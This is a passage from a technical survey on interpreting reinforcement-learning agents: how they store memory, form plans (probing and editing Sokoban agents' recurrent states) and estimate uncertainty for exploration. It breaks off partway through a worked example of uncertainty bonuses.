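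Poor exploration can look like poor memory too. Malegaonkar and colleagues tested agents in a maze that showed them only a small area around themselves. The agents had to find a cue near the start and recall it at a distant junction. Those with three of the memory networks chose correctly about half the time, no better than chance. When the researchers added a reward for visiting new places, agents with these networks chose correctly at least 68% of the time in every training run. The networks could retain the cue, but without the extra reward the agents had not learned to go and look at it. Anyone using an observability gap to measure memory would mistake this failure to explore for a failure of memory.

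### Value smearing and contaminated memory

In fully observable games, Wang and colleagues found a significant part of the recall density in the first two-thirds of the episode, in all the games and with all the memory networks. The density should lie at the very end, because the current frame contains everything needed to estimate the return. Their maps even highlighted past frames that showed an empty board. They call this "value smearing". It also occurred with two other training algorithms and in an agent trained to predict only its immediate reward.

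They then tested the effect of the past by recording episodes, adding noise to one frame, and running the network through the recording again. They compared relative Q-values, which are the Q-values minus their average over the actions, to ignore shifts that affect all actions equally. In pole balancing, a noisy frame could still change the LRU agent's preferred action 50 or even 100 steps later. The later frames were unchanged, so the effect must have come through the memory.

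Noise also produces images unlike any in the network's training, which the image-processing part of the network may handle badly. Wang and colleagues therefore shuffled the first few frames of an episode instead, so that each frame was familiar and only the order was wrong. The agent's later preferences still changed. They call this lasting disturbance "recurrent state contamination", although a transformer, which has no recurrent state, showed a similar effect.

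These tests show that earlier frames can cause an agent's later preferences. They don't measure how much reward the agent would lose, because the later frames were recorded and did not change when its choices did.

### Redundant frames and irrelevant frames

It is less certain that the agents were using irrelevant frames. In the fully observable corridor, the agent sees the lamp's signal at all five steps. One network could use only the signal at the junction, while another averages all five. The averaging network has 80% of its recall density on past frames. But the five signals are the same within each walk, so the two networks compute the same values and make the same turns. The past frames contain relevant information, but they are redundant because the current frame contains it too.

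The difference appears only when a frame is altered. Suppose "left" counts as 1 and "right" as −1, and the averaging network turns left if the average is positive. Flipping one past display lowers the average from 1 to 0.6, and the agent still turns left. If noise made that display register as −9, the average would be −1 and the agent would turn right. Smearing can therefore make an agent fragile without causing mistakes in ordinary play.

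The highlighted empty boards are harder to explain as redundancy, though even an empty board can show where the agent has moved. A cleaner test, which would need no unnatural images, would swap recurrent states between two real episodes that reach the same frame of a fully observable game by different routes. If the action changed, it would depend on a part of the past that had no bearing on the return.

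Recall density also doesn't show the size of an effect. If the gradients at the junction are 0.4 for the lamp's frame, 0.1 for the current frame and zero for the rest, the lamp's share is 0.8. If both gradients were a thousand times smaller, its share would still be 0.8, but dimming the lamp slightly would change almost nothing. To find out whether the past changed the action, a researcher has to change what the agent remembers.

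### Clearing, blocking and swapping a memory

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, ran this kind of test on a transformer agent that keeps up to 32 recent steps in a working buffer and summarizes everything older in four vectors. When the buffer is full, the network writes a new summary from the old one and the buffer, then clears the buffer. It learns what to keep in the summary only from the effect on its reward.

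In one task, the agent repeatedly searches the same dark room for a hidden key and door. Its memory lasts through all the attempts, so the present task here is longer than a single attempt. In another task, the agent watches a stream of 104 cards in four categories and must say at each step how many cards of a given category have appeared. A third task uses a corridor of 128 squares, much like Bakker's, where a cue at the start shows which way to turn at the end.

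An agent trained without a summary did far worse:

| Task | With summary | Trained without summary |
|---|---|---|
| Dark room, doors per 500 steps | 29.1 | 2.0 |
| Card counting, accuracy | 98.9% | 68.0% |
| Corridor, correct turns | 100% | 51.4% |

This comparison shows that the tasks reward memory. To find out whether a trained agent's decisions depend on the summary, Wang, Xue and colleagues froze its weights and intervened in three ways:

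- Clearing: they reset the summary to its initial value each time the agent would have used a new one. This removed its benefit in every task and every training run. In the corridor, success fell to the level of an agent that always turns the same way.
- Blocking: they left the summary in place but subtracted an amount β from the attention scores that let decisions read it. Performance got worse as β grew. With β infinite, the summary was unreadable, and the agent did no better in the dark room than one trained without a summary.
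- Swapping: they replaced the summary with one from another task at the same stage. In the dark room, the agent's next attempt went first to the other room's key position far more often than usual. In card counting, it answered with the other task's counts until the next rewrite moved its answers partly back towards its own.

Clearing corresponds to erasing the memory of the lamp, and swapping corresponds to changing "left" to "right". Clearing shows that the agent needs the summary, but the size of the drop in performance can be misleading. In card counting, the cleared agent did much worse than the one trained without a summary, because it had never learned to act using the buffer alone and had encountered an initial summary only at the start of a task. Swapping avoids this problem because the network produced the new summary at the same stage of a similar task. Swapping also shows that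 the content of the summary determines where the agent goes.

Attention weights would not have shown this. The agent did attend more to the summary than the agent trained without one attended to the corresponding positions. But it attended to the summary barely more for questions about cards that survived only there than for other questions at the same point in the buffer. An observer could therefore hardly tell from the weights alone which answers the agent could have found in the buffer. A probe can read the card counts from the summary almost perfectly, but that alone doesn't show that the agent uses them.

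### When memory makes an agent worse

An agent's actions can depend on its memory without benefiting from it. Wang, Xue and colleagues let agents run the same maze repeatedly for 4,000 steps, eight times as long as any task in training. They compared agents that kept their memory throughout with the same agents when their memory was empty at the start of every attempt. These are the goals reached in the last 500 steps:

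| Agent | Memory kept | Memory wiped at each attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Single summary, rewritten | 26.6 | 22.2 |
| GRU | 19.1 | 15.7 |
| Memo, which accumulates summaries | 1.8 | 22.2 |
| Transformer with its full history | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Wiping Memo's accumulated summaries restored its performance, so the summaries had caused it to perform poorly. The full-history transformer did just as badly with its memory wiped, so what it had kept from earlier attempts can't explain its failure. Wang, Xue and colleagues treat these comparisons as descriptive because they did not compute intervals for them, but the contrast for Memo is very large.

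The rewritten summary could also mislead the agent. When the dark room changed every 500 steps, the agent with the summary opened a door in only 34% of the later rooms. The agent trained without a summary did so in 72%, although it couldn't then repeat its success. Wang, Xue and colleagues suggest that information about the old room biased the search in the new one, but they did not identify which information.

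### Retrieved episodes as explanations

Some agents consult a store of past situations when they act. A retrieved record describes a particular situation, so it is easier to interpret than a recurrent state and could itself serve as the explanation. Blakeman and Mareschal (2022), in *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory*, build explanations this way. Their agent has a neural network and a small table of states for which the network's value estimates were poor, each with a value of its own. For each new state, the program finds the closest record and combines the two estimates:

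value = β × stored value + (1 − β) × network's value

The weight β approaches 1 as the current state gets closer to the record. To produce an explanation, the program follows these steps:

1. Run the trained agent through one episode. At each step, note the closest record, its value, β and the action taken.
2. If a record occurs more than once, keep only the entry with the highest β.
3. Remove entries with β below 0.5, because the network contributed most of the estimate there.
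4. Present the remaining situations and actions in order.

The result is a short list of key decisions. In a grid world, for example, the list includes some of the squares on the route to the goal and the move the agent made at each.

Blakeman and Mareschal tested the lists by giving them to new agents. In two grid worlds, agents that received a list from the best fully trained agent solved the task in about 250 episodes, much faster than agents without one. Lists from earlier in that agent's training also sped up learning but usually led to worse final performance. As a control, other agents received a random selection of the records that the original agent had used. These agents did only slightly worse in the grid worlds, but much worse in a task where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill.

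These tests show that the lists contain useful instructions, but not that they explain the original agent's actions. As Blakeman and Mareschal point out, the stored values can help a new agent even when the actions don't.

The weight β is part of the agent's own calculation, which is one advantage over an attribution computed afterwards. But a high β doesn't mean the record caused the action. If the network's estimate equals the stored value, removing the record changes nothing. In versions of the agent that learn a separate policy, the combined value trains that policy but doesn't select the action, so a record retrieved at that step can't have caused it. A direct test would be to delete the record and run the same step again.

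A search of the store also has to compare more than the current observation. Otherwise, the corridor agent retrieves the same record at the junction on every walk, and that record can't explain why the agent turned left on one walk and right on another.

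## Memory: what the agent has stored

A person can read a retrieved record directly, but a recurrent state is a list of unlabelled numbers. Swapping two recurrent states shows whether an action depends on the past, and recall density gives each past frame's share of the gradient, but neither method shows what the numbers mean.

### Present, readable and used

Information about the lamp is present in the corridor agent's recurrent state if some function, however complicated, can recover it from that state. The information is readable if a simple probe can recover it. The probe is usually linear, meaning that it compares a weighted sum of the numbers in the state with a threshold. The policy uses the information if changing it inside the network would change the action.

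Suppose the network stores two numbers, each 1 or −1. The first is random, and the second equals it if the lamp showed left and differs from it if the lamp showed right. The product of the two numbers fully determines the lamp's side. But a linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, so its accuracy is at most 75%. If the agent's output layer is also linear, it has the same limit, and the agent will sometimes turn the wrong way despite having stored the right information.

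Readable information can also be unused, like the remembered side when the penalty for reading the sign is only 0.1.

### Turning a network into a finite-state machine

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, hypothesize that many recurrent networks keep track of a few discrete facts, even though their memory is continuous. They convert a recurrent policy network into a Moore machine, which has a finite set of memory states, each with a fixed action, and a table that gives the next memory state for every pair of current memory state and observation.

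The conversion relies on autoencoders, networks that compress their input into a short code and then reconstruct the input from it. Here each number in the code can only be −1, 0 or 1. The method has six steps:

1. Run the trained agent and record its recurrent states and the features its encoder extracts from each observation.
2. Train one autoencoder on the recurrent states and another on the features.
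3. Insert both into the agent, so that everything it remembers or observes has to pass through a code.
4. If the agent's score drops, train it further to match the original's action probabilities.
5. Run it again. Each distinct memory code becomes a state of the machine, each distinct observation code becomes a symbol, and the recorded transitions fill the table.
6. Minimise the machine by merging states that lead to the same actions whatever the agent observes next, and by merging observations that have the same effects.

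The last step, minimisation, removes information that the policy doesn't use. With a penalty of 0.3, the corridor agent's machine needs two states for walking in the dark, one for each side of the lamp, because the two states lead to different turns. With a penalty of 0.1, both states lead to the sign, so minimisation merges them, even if the network had a separate code for each side.

Koul and colleagues tested the method on three artificial tasks for which they knew the smallest correct machine. In each, the agent had to identify which of four hidden modes was active. One task required only the current observation, one required only counting steps, and one required both. They tried four combinations of code sizes per task, and the method found the smallest correct machine in 11 of the 12 cases. In the remaining case, it produced 50 states instead of 10, and the agent was right 98% of the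 time.

They then applied it to six Atari games. The ranges below cover four combinations of code sizes:

| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | Memory states | Observation symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

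The Pong machine had about 380 states before minimisation. The smallest version had three, one for each action, and each observation led to the same state whatever the previous state had been. Koul and colleagues concluded that the Pong policy did not use memory. The Freeway and Bowling policies did not depend on the observations. In Freeway the agent always moved up, and in Bowling it performed an opening sequence of actions and then repeated a loop. The policies for the other three games used both memory and observations.

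The machines for Breakout and Space Invaders scored well below the original networks. In Breakout, a player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first wall of bricks. The machine never pressed it because the autoencoders had reconstructed this rare situation badly, so its game timed out. An extracted machine can therefore be accurate for most of a game but wrong at a crucial moment.

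### Decision points and the smallest machine

In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) argue that minimisation makes machines harder to understand. It merges logically equivalent states, so frames from different moments in a rally can end up in one state. A person looking at the three-state Pong machine can't tell where in the game an observation made a difference.

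They keep the full machine and simplify only how it is drawn. For example, a long chain of states without branches becomes a single arrow, and several arrows between the same two states become one. This leaves the decision points, the states from which different observations lead to different next states. In one of the Pong machines, only one decision point remained. The agent reached it once per rally and then entered one of three loops.

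To find out what determined the choice, Danesh and colleagues compared pairs of frames that led into different loops. Their attribution method, which divides the difference between the two frames' codes among the pixels, highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles. The frames were almost identical, but the ball starts each rally in a very slightly different place in odd and even rounds, and the agent was using that difference to choose its loop. The highlighted pixels could look like sensible play on their own.

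They then used functional pruning to test whether the choice mattered. The program removes one branch at a decision point, sends the agent down the most frequent branch instead, and measures the score. It keeps the change if the score stays within a set tolerance. After pruning, the policies for all seven Atari games they studied scored at least as well as before and had no decision points left, so each was a fixed sequence of actions that did not depend on the screen. One Space Invaders machine went from 102 decision points to none and scored 1,820 both times.

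This seems to contradict the earlier result that the Pong policy needs observations but no memory. Both results can be true because the games were deterministic. If every game unfolds in the same way, the current frame and the time elapsed can each be inferred from the other, so the agent can play from either one. Recorded games can't show which one the original network relies on, because the two always match. A researcher would have to break that match, for instance by giving the network a frame from one moment and a recurrent state from another.

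Pruning also tests only whether a policy needs its observations to perform well, not whether the original policy used them. The unpruned Pong agent did respond to the ball's starting position. Danesh and colleagues compare this to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes by whether the temperature is an odd or even number. The temperature determines the route but doesn't affect how soon the driver arrives.

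In tasks with some randomness, observations did matter. When the task was balancing a pole on a cart, pruning left two decision points, and the agent switched direction mainly according to the pole's velocity. When it was landing a spacecraft, pruning left 184 or 230, depending on the code size, which is too many to describe briefly. In randomised versions of Atari games, different episodes passed through largely different states, so the machines revealed little. Danesh and colleagues suggest that either the method fails on these games or the networks store many separate action sequences.

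### Information about the belief

A researcher can choose a quantity in advance and measure how much information the recurrent state holds about it, instead of asking what distinctions the network makes. The belief is an obvious choice, because an agent that has the exact belief needs no other memory. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) measured this during training, in tasks where they could compute the belief or approximate it closely.

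Their measure is the mutual information between the recurrent state h and the belief b:

I(h; b) = Σ p(h, b) log₂ [p(h, b) ÷ (p(h) p(b))], summed over all pairs of h and b

The mutual information is zero if h reveals nothing about b. In the corridor, the belief in "left" is 0.8 on half of all walks and 0.2 on the other half. If the agent remembers the lamp's side, each of the two matching pairs of h and b has a probability of 0.5, compared with 0.25 if h and b were independent. The mutual information is then log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

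A recurrent state has too many possible values for anyone to count pairs in this way, so Lambrechts and colleagues estimate the information with a further neural network, T. It receives real pairs, in which h and b come from the same history, and shuffled pairs, in which they come from different ones. Training raises the quantity

average of T over real pairs − log (average of e^T over shuffled pairs)

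which can never exceed the true mutual information, apart from sampling error. In the corridor, the best T gives matching pairs a score of log 2 and mismatched pairs an extremely low score. Half of the shuffled pairs match by chance, so the average of e^T over them is 0.5 × 2 = 1, and its logarithm is 0. The estimate is log 2, or 1 bit, as it should be.

They trained agents with five kinds of recurrent network, four times each. Two tasks were versions of Bakker's maze, one of which sometimes moved the agent at random. In two others, the agent climbed a mountain knowing only its approximate altitude. Information about the belief and return both increased during training, with these correlations:

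| Task | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Maze, corridor length 50 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Maze, corridor length 100 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Maze, length 50, random moves | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain, known orientation | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Mountain, unknown orientation | 0.60 | 0.62 |

Some of this correlation would arise from training alone, since training improves both quantities. But at the same stage of training, the types of network with higher returns generally had more information. In the first maze, no network with less than 5 bits reached the maximum return. A successful agent could have at most 6.67 bits, because it visits 102 states equally often and log₂ 102 = 6.67. The best agents reached about 6.5 bits. (The 6.67 bits is the entropy of the distribution over which belief occurs. The entropy of a single belief is a different quantity, which measures how unsure the agent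 is.)

These totals can be misleading, because most of the information concerns the agent's position and only one bit concerns the treasure's location, which determines the turn at the junction. The 102 states combine 51 positions with two possible treasure locations. An agent that knew its exact position but had forgotten where the treasure was would have log₂ 51 = 5.67 bits, more than the 5-bit minimum, but would choose at random at the junction.

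High mutual information doesn't show that the network stores probabilities either. If the corridor agent remembers only "left" or "right", its memory still has the maximum 1 bit of mutual information with its belief, because each side always goes with the same belief. Mutual information measures how far two quantities determine each other, whatever form they take, so a high value shows that the information is present but not how easily it can be read out.

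Lambrechts and colleagues come closest to addressing whether the policy uses what the agent has stored. They added irrelevant variables that drift at random and that the agent observes with noise. As training progressed, the recurrent state held more information about the relevant part of the belief and less about the irrelevant part, as one would expect if the network keeps what it needs. But with four irrelevant variables in the maze, the recurrent state still held more bits about them than about the relevant part, because there was more to know about them. The number of bits is therefore a poor guide to what the policy uses. The main experiments did not alter the recurrent state to see whether the agent would act differently.

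### Why a linear memory can be enough

Some of the most successful memory networks are simpler than this account of beliefs would suggest. A linear recurrent network updates its memory z by multiplying it by a matrix A and adding a function of the new input:

zₜ = A zₜ₋₁ + φ(inputₜ)

*Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) shows that in some environments a linear recurrent network can track a belief exactly, provided it stores logarithms of probabilities. This is not obvious, because Bayes' rule isn't linear.

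The belief update spreads the old belief over the possible next states, multiplies by the probability of the new observation, and rescales. In logarithms, the multiplication becomes an addition, and the network can leave the rescaling until it uses the probabilities. Only the spreading step is a problem, because it adds up probabilities from several previous states, and the logarithm of a sum is not a linear function of the separate logarithms. If every state leads to exactly one next state and no two states lead to the same one, there is nothing to add up, and the spreading step only moves the stored numbers to new places, which a matrix can do.

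The tiger problem of Kaelbling and colleagues is the simplest example of this. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so A is 1. A growl from the left multiplies the odds that the tiger is on the left by 0.85 ÷ 0.15 = 5.67, which adds 1.73 to their natural logarithm. A growl from the right subtracts the same amount. Once the agent has heard two more growls from the left than from the right, the log-odds are 3.47, a probability of 0.97. An agent that stores only the difference between the two counts is therefore storing the log-odds in units of 1.73. A linear probe could read the log-odds exactly, but not the probability, which is a nonlinear function of the log-odds.

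For environments with occasional random transitions, Zhao and colleagues propose a memory that gradually discounts old evidence:

wₜ = (1 − δ) P wₜ₋₁ + δ × log-probability of the new observation under each state

The matrix P moves the numbers according to the usual transitions, excluding states the environment passes through only once. A larger δ lets the memory recover sooner after an unexpected transition but makes it more sensitive to misleading observations. If ε is the size of the random part of the transitions, the probability of identifying the wrong state eventually falls to the order of ε log(1/ε), the best rate that exact Bayesian updating also achieves. When transitions depend on the agent's actions, P has to change with the action.

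These results explain why a linear memory can be enough, but not what a particular trained network has learned. The construction needs one number for every state of the world, which is infeasible for most realistic tasks. One of the functions it requires is also unlike those in common network designs, and Zhao and colleagues do not establish how well standard networks can approximate it.

### A plan in the recurrent state

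Memory can also hold the results of an agent's own computation. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent sees the whole board at every step, so it doesn't need to remember anything it has seen, but it may still benefit from keeping a plan from one step to the next.

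In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for such a plan in an agent that nobody had designed to make one. The agent is model-free, meaning it has no separate component for predicting what its actions will do. Its memory has three recurrent layers, each of which keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. The network updates all three layers three times before each move, and each update is called a tick.

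Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. Each probe received only the 32 numbers for that square in one layer, and had 160 adjustable weights. Because "never" is correct for most squares, they measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the rates of false alarms and misses, and averaged it over the five answers. The probes did far better than control probes that received the board itself, even when the controls could also use the eight neighbouring squares. The probes' performance therefore came mostly from the agent's computation rather than their own.

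The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board. They also changed before the agent moved. In some levels, a route first ran through a corridor where pushing the box would have blocked the agent's way, and a longer route replaced it a few ticks later. Other routes grew forwards from a box or backwards from a target. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five steps, its predictions improved over the 15 extra ticks.

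None of this shows that the agent follows the plan. A network could choose its moves by other means and predict its future moves as a side effect. Even though the predictions improve before the agent moves, they could still be a side effect that improves at the same time as the real decision.

### Writing in a different plan

To test whether the agent uses what it has stored, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the same end. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers then altered its memory while it played. At every step, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the memory at squares along the short route. At the first square of the long route, they added the weights for the direction that leads along it, until the agent had taken that step. The intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route.

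There were 200 levels in which the route was the agent's own and 200 in which it was a box's. As a control, the researchers added weights from untrained probes with random values, scaled to a similar size. These are the average success rates over five probes:

| Layer altered | Agent's route, trained | Agent's route, random | Box's route, trained | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
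| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers had marked only the first square of the long route, so the agent had to complete most of it without further guidance. In the examples they show, the probes also detected a complete new route a few steps later. This is good evidence that the altered numbers are part of a plan that the agent extends and follows.

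Probes with random weights sent the agent the long way in roughly 30% of levels, with a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points across probes. Merely disturbing the squares on the short route seems to be enough to divert the agent in some cases. For a box's route in the first layer, the trained probes beat the random ones by only 25 points, so the evidence there is much weaker than in the third layer. The levels were also handmade to offer one clear alternative route, which ordinary levels may not have.

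### Predictive probes with little effect

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test on a separately trained network of the same design. They tried to change individual steps of the plan on difficult standard levels. They made the smallest change to the memory that raised the probe's score for the new direction to a chosen level, then counted how often the agent's behaviour changed to match. For the best case, they counted a success if any of the alternatives worked.

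| What the probe predicts | F1 score, out of 100 | Behaviour follows, average | Behaviour follows, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of boxes | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box has only a somewhat lower F1 score than the probe for box directions, but its average effect on behaviour is one-ninth as large. The probe for the agent's own direction, which worked well in the handmade levels, had little effect here.

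A probe can fail in this way even when it has found the right information. Suppose the corridor agent has an unused copy of its memory, and both the memory and the copy are 1 for "left" and −1 for "right". They always agree, so a probe that computes 0.2 × memory + 0.8 × copy is perfectly accurate. The smallest change that moves the probe's output from 1 to −1 lowers the copy to −1.35 but the memory only to 0.41. The probe now reads "right", but the agent still turns left. Because the edit mostly changed the unused copy, someone who saw only this result might wrongly conclude that the agent doesn't use the lamp.

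In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a follow-up on the 2024 network, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected each of the network's 96 channels. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square, one per channel. In many channels, which they call path channels, a high value on a square meant that a box or the agent would later move from there in a particular direction. The earlier probes had given weight to path channels, but also to others that were merely correlated with them. Editing the path channels directly raised the best-case success rate from 20.7% to 53.2% for the agent's direction, but only from 82.5% to 86.3% for boxes. They explain that the agent's rate is still low because its path channels matter only when it isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves when it was.

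Editing the channels that hold the agent's next action worked 99.7% of the time. But these channels feed almost directly into the output, so editing them is close to choosing the action by hand and reveals little about how the agent arrives at an action.

To better test the plan's role, the researchers set the values a channel had stored from earlier steps to zero, so the network had to recompute them from the current observation alone. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing it to the 37 other channels reduced the share by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for a random 37 of the path channels, so the difference isn't due to the number of channels.

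The researchers also used the path channels to trace how the network builds its plan. Small sets of weights extend a route one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it. Where two directions compete on the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. When the researchers removed the connections between two competing directions, both routes remained active. The agent usually favours shorter routes because they connect the box and the target first, and it does not store this preference as a number.

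The two Taufeeque papers differ on how closely this resembles a search through possible plans. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a stored value for each plan, didn't find one, and concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't generate several plans and pick the best. The 2025 paper describes competing routes and a mechanism that selects between them, and argues that the path channels act somewhat like values. A probe for the value of a whole plan would not have found that mechanism, because the selection happens square by square.

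Researchers have begun to apply the same kind of test outside games. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) edits a driving model's internal predictions about surrounding vehicles and checks whether the model's planned path changes. For the model trained by reinforcement learning, the plan changed in 37 of 58 cases. But the researchers read the plan with a second probe, so the result is evidence only that the predictions influence something that resembles a plan. The edits would have to change the car's actual movements to show that the model uses the predictions to drive.

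## Uncertainty: its kinds, its sources and its effect on action

An agent can remember everything useful about the past and still be uncertain. For example, the corridor agent that remembers "left" will find nothing on one left turn in five. Whether this uncertainty affects the agent's actions depends on what kind it is and on whether the agent uses it to choose them.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

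An agent has state uncertainty when its observations don't determine which state the world is in. At the junction, the prize is already on one side, but the agent can't be sure which, so it gives "left" a probability of 0.8.

Inherent uncertainty, often called aleatoric in the literature, is the randomness in the return that remains even when the agent knows everything it could observe. For example, if a coin toss after a correct turn decided whether the agent got the prize, no lamp or sign could reveal the result in advance.

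Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited training experience. Suppose the lamp was right on 8 of an agent's first 10 walks. If the agent starts by treating every reliability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, Bayes' rule gives an estimate of the lamp's reliability of 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.12. After 800 correct signals in 1,000 walks, the estimate is 0.80 and the standard deviation is 0.013. But however long the agent trains, the return from a left turn after a "left" signal is still either 1 or 0, with a standard deviation of 0.4.

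*Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt, 2023) distinguishes uncertainty about the value, which is an average, from the spread of the returns. More data generally narrows the uncertainty about the value but does not change the spread of the returns.

State uncertainty and inherent uncertainty can overlap. An agent that does not know which side the prize is on has state uncertainty. If it can observe only the lamp and its own position, this uncertainty also appears as randomness in the return that no observation can remove.

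A policy's randomness is none of these three. The corridor agent can turn left every time on a belief of only 0.8, and an agent that knows two routes are equally short may pick one at random without being uncertain about anything. Many training programs also use ε-greedy, which makes the agent take a random action with a small probability ε. *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues, 2018) notes that this only adds noise to the actions. The noise is the same whether the agent knows a situation well or has never encountered it.

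### Estimating epistemic uncertainty

The simplest estimate comes from an ensemble, a set of networks trained independently on the same task. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, have each network k output both an expected value μₖ and a spread σₖ. The average spread estimates the inherent uncertainty, and the disagreement between the networks estimates the epistemic uncertainty:

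u = (1/K) Σ (μₖ − μ)², summed over the K networks, where μ is their average

If three networks estimate the value of a left turn as 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the variance u is 0.0067, a standard deviation of about 0.08. Monte Carlo dropout is a variant that takes less computation because it trains only one network. It switches off random units on each pass, so the same network produces several estimates.

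Charpentier and colleagues argue that an agent's epistemic uncertainty should fall as it trains longer in one environment and should be higher in very different environments. Neither dropout nor ensembles guarantee this. Dropout estimates provably don't shrink towards zero with more data, and Charpentier and colleagues know of no explicit evidence that ensemble estimates do. Both methods may also give meaningless estimates for extreme inputs. Ensemble networks of the same design can agree on a wrong value for a state that none of them has encountered.

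Agents with memory present a similar difficulty. *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks* (2025) derives uncertainty estimates from recurrent agents that were not designed to provide them, and finds that the estimates are overconfident.

An agent also has to consider uncertainty that lies several steps ahead, because a familiar action may lead to an unfamiliar place. O'Donoghue and colleagues handle this with an equation that has the same form as the one for Q-values:

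u(s, a) = ν(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) π(a′ | s′) u(s′, a′), summed over next states and actions

Here ν is the local uncertainty, which in simple cases is roughly a constant divided by the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s. P is the agent's average estimate of the transition probabilities, and π is its policy. If the policy is fixed, average rewards lie in a known range, and the agent can't return to a state within an episode, then u is provably at least as large as the variance of the agent's beliefs about the Q-value.

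The equation adds variances, because adding standard deviations would overstate the agent's uncertainty about a chain of states. Suppose one action brings a single reward with variance σ², and another leads through a chain of ten states whose rewards each have variance σ²/10. After n tries of each action, the agent is equally uncertain about their values, and both variances are σ²/n. A method that adds a bonus for the standard deviation at each state makes the chain's bonus √10 ≈ 3.2 times too large. The agent would have to try the chain ten times as often as the other action to make the two bonuses equal.

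The proof's assumptions fail in a deep network, where O'Donoghue and colleagues call their method a heuristic. It still improved DQN, a standard game-playing agent, on 51 of 57 Atari games when it replaced ε-greedy. The median score rose from 79% of an expert human's to 95%, and to 126% in a version that passed uncertainty back over 150 steps at a time. These scores show that the signal was useful for exploration, but they are weak evidence that u was an accurate variance, since any signal that sends an agent to new places might help.

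### Why deep estimates fail

*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) examines why estimates of epistemic uncertainty remain unreliable in deep networks. The networks it studies produce many versions of the same value estimate, each the sum of a fixed random function and a trainable one. Where the agent has data, training makes the trainable part cancel the random part, so the versions agree. Elsewhere the random parts are not cancelled, so the versions differ, and the spread between them represents epistemic uncertainty.

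They found three kinds of failure:

- Representation: in a simple curve-fitting test, an ensemble and the usual kind of random function both became confident in the gaps between clusters of data. Random functions that vary over a chosen distance stayed uncertain there.
- Propagation: an agent learns the value of one state partly from its estimate for the next. The random function g then enters the learning target as if the reward were r + γg(s′, a′) − g(s, a), and this noise destabilises the value estimate. Training separate networks for the reward and the uncertainty prevents the leak.
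- Optimisation: exploring reduces the uncertainty that the agent is pursuing, so its target keeps moving. In a U-shaped maze, more and more neurons became inactive and the agent eventually stopped reaching new places. Moving the weights part of the way back to random values at regular intervals kept it exploring.

The DEVOTE algorithm combines the three remedies. In three tasks without rewards, it reached at least as many new states as the best of four other methods. It also earned the highest return in two tasks where a simulated body had to find a goal that the easily available rewards did not lead to. These results are averages over five training runs per task. Removing each remedy in turn showed that all three contributed in the two continuous exploration tasks.

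Diaz-Bone and colleagues do not guarantee that the estimates are calibrated, that is, that their size matches the actual errors. They also found that exploration improved when the network passed back only the absolute size of the differences. They call the result an estimate of reachable novelty. A large u in DEVOTE therefore means that unfamiliar situations lie ahead, which is not quite the same as doubt about the value, because an agent could be sure that an unfamiliar region is worthless.

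### When a bonus causes an action

Many exploring agents choose the action with the highest Q + βu, where β sets how much uncertainty counts. Here u is on the same scale as Q, like a standard deviation. Suppose an agent has two actions with Q-values of 1.0 and 0.9, uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.4, and β = 0.5. The table shows what happens when a researcher changes one part of the calculation:

| Change | Score of first action | Score of second action | Choice |
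|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.05 | 1.10 | second |
| β set to 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | first |
| second action's u set to 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.95 | first |
| both values of u set to 0.4 | 1.20 | 1.10 | first |

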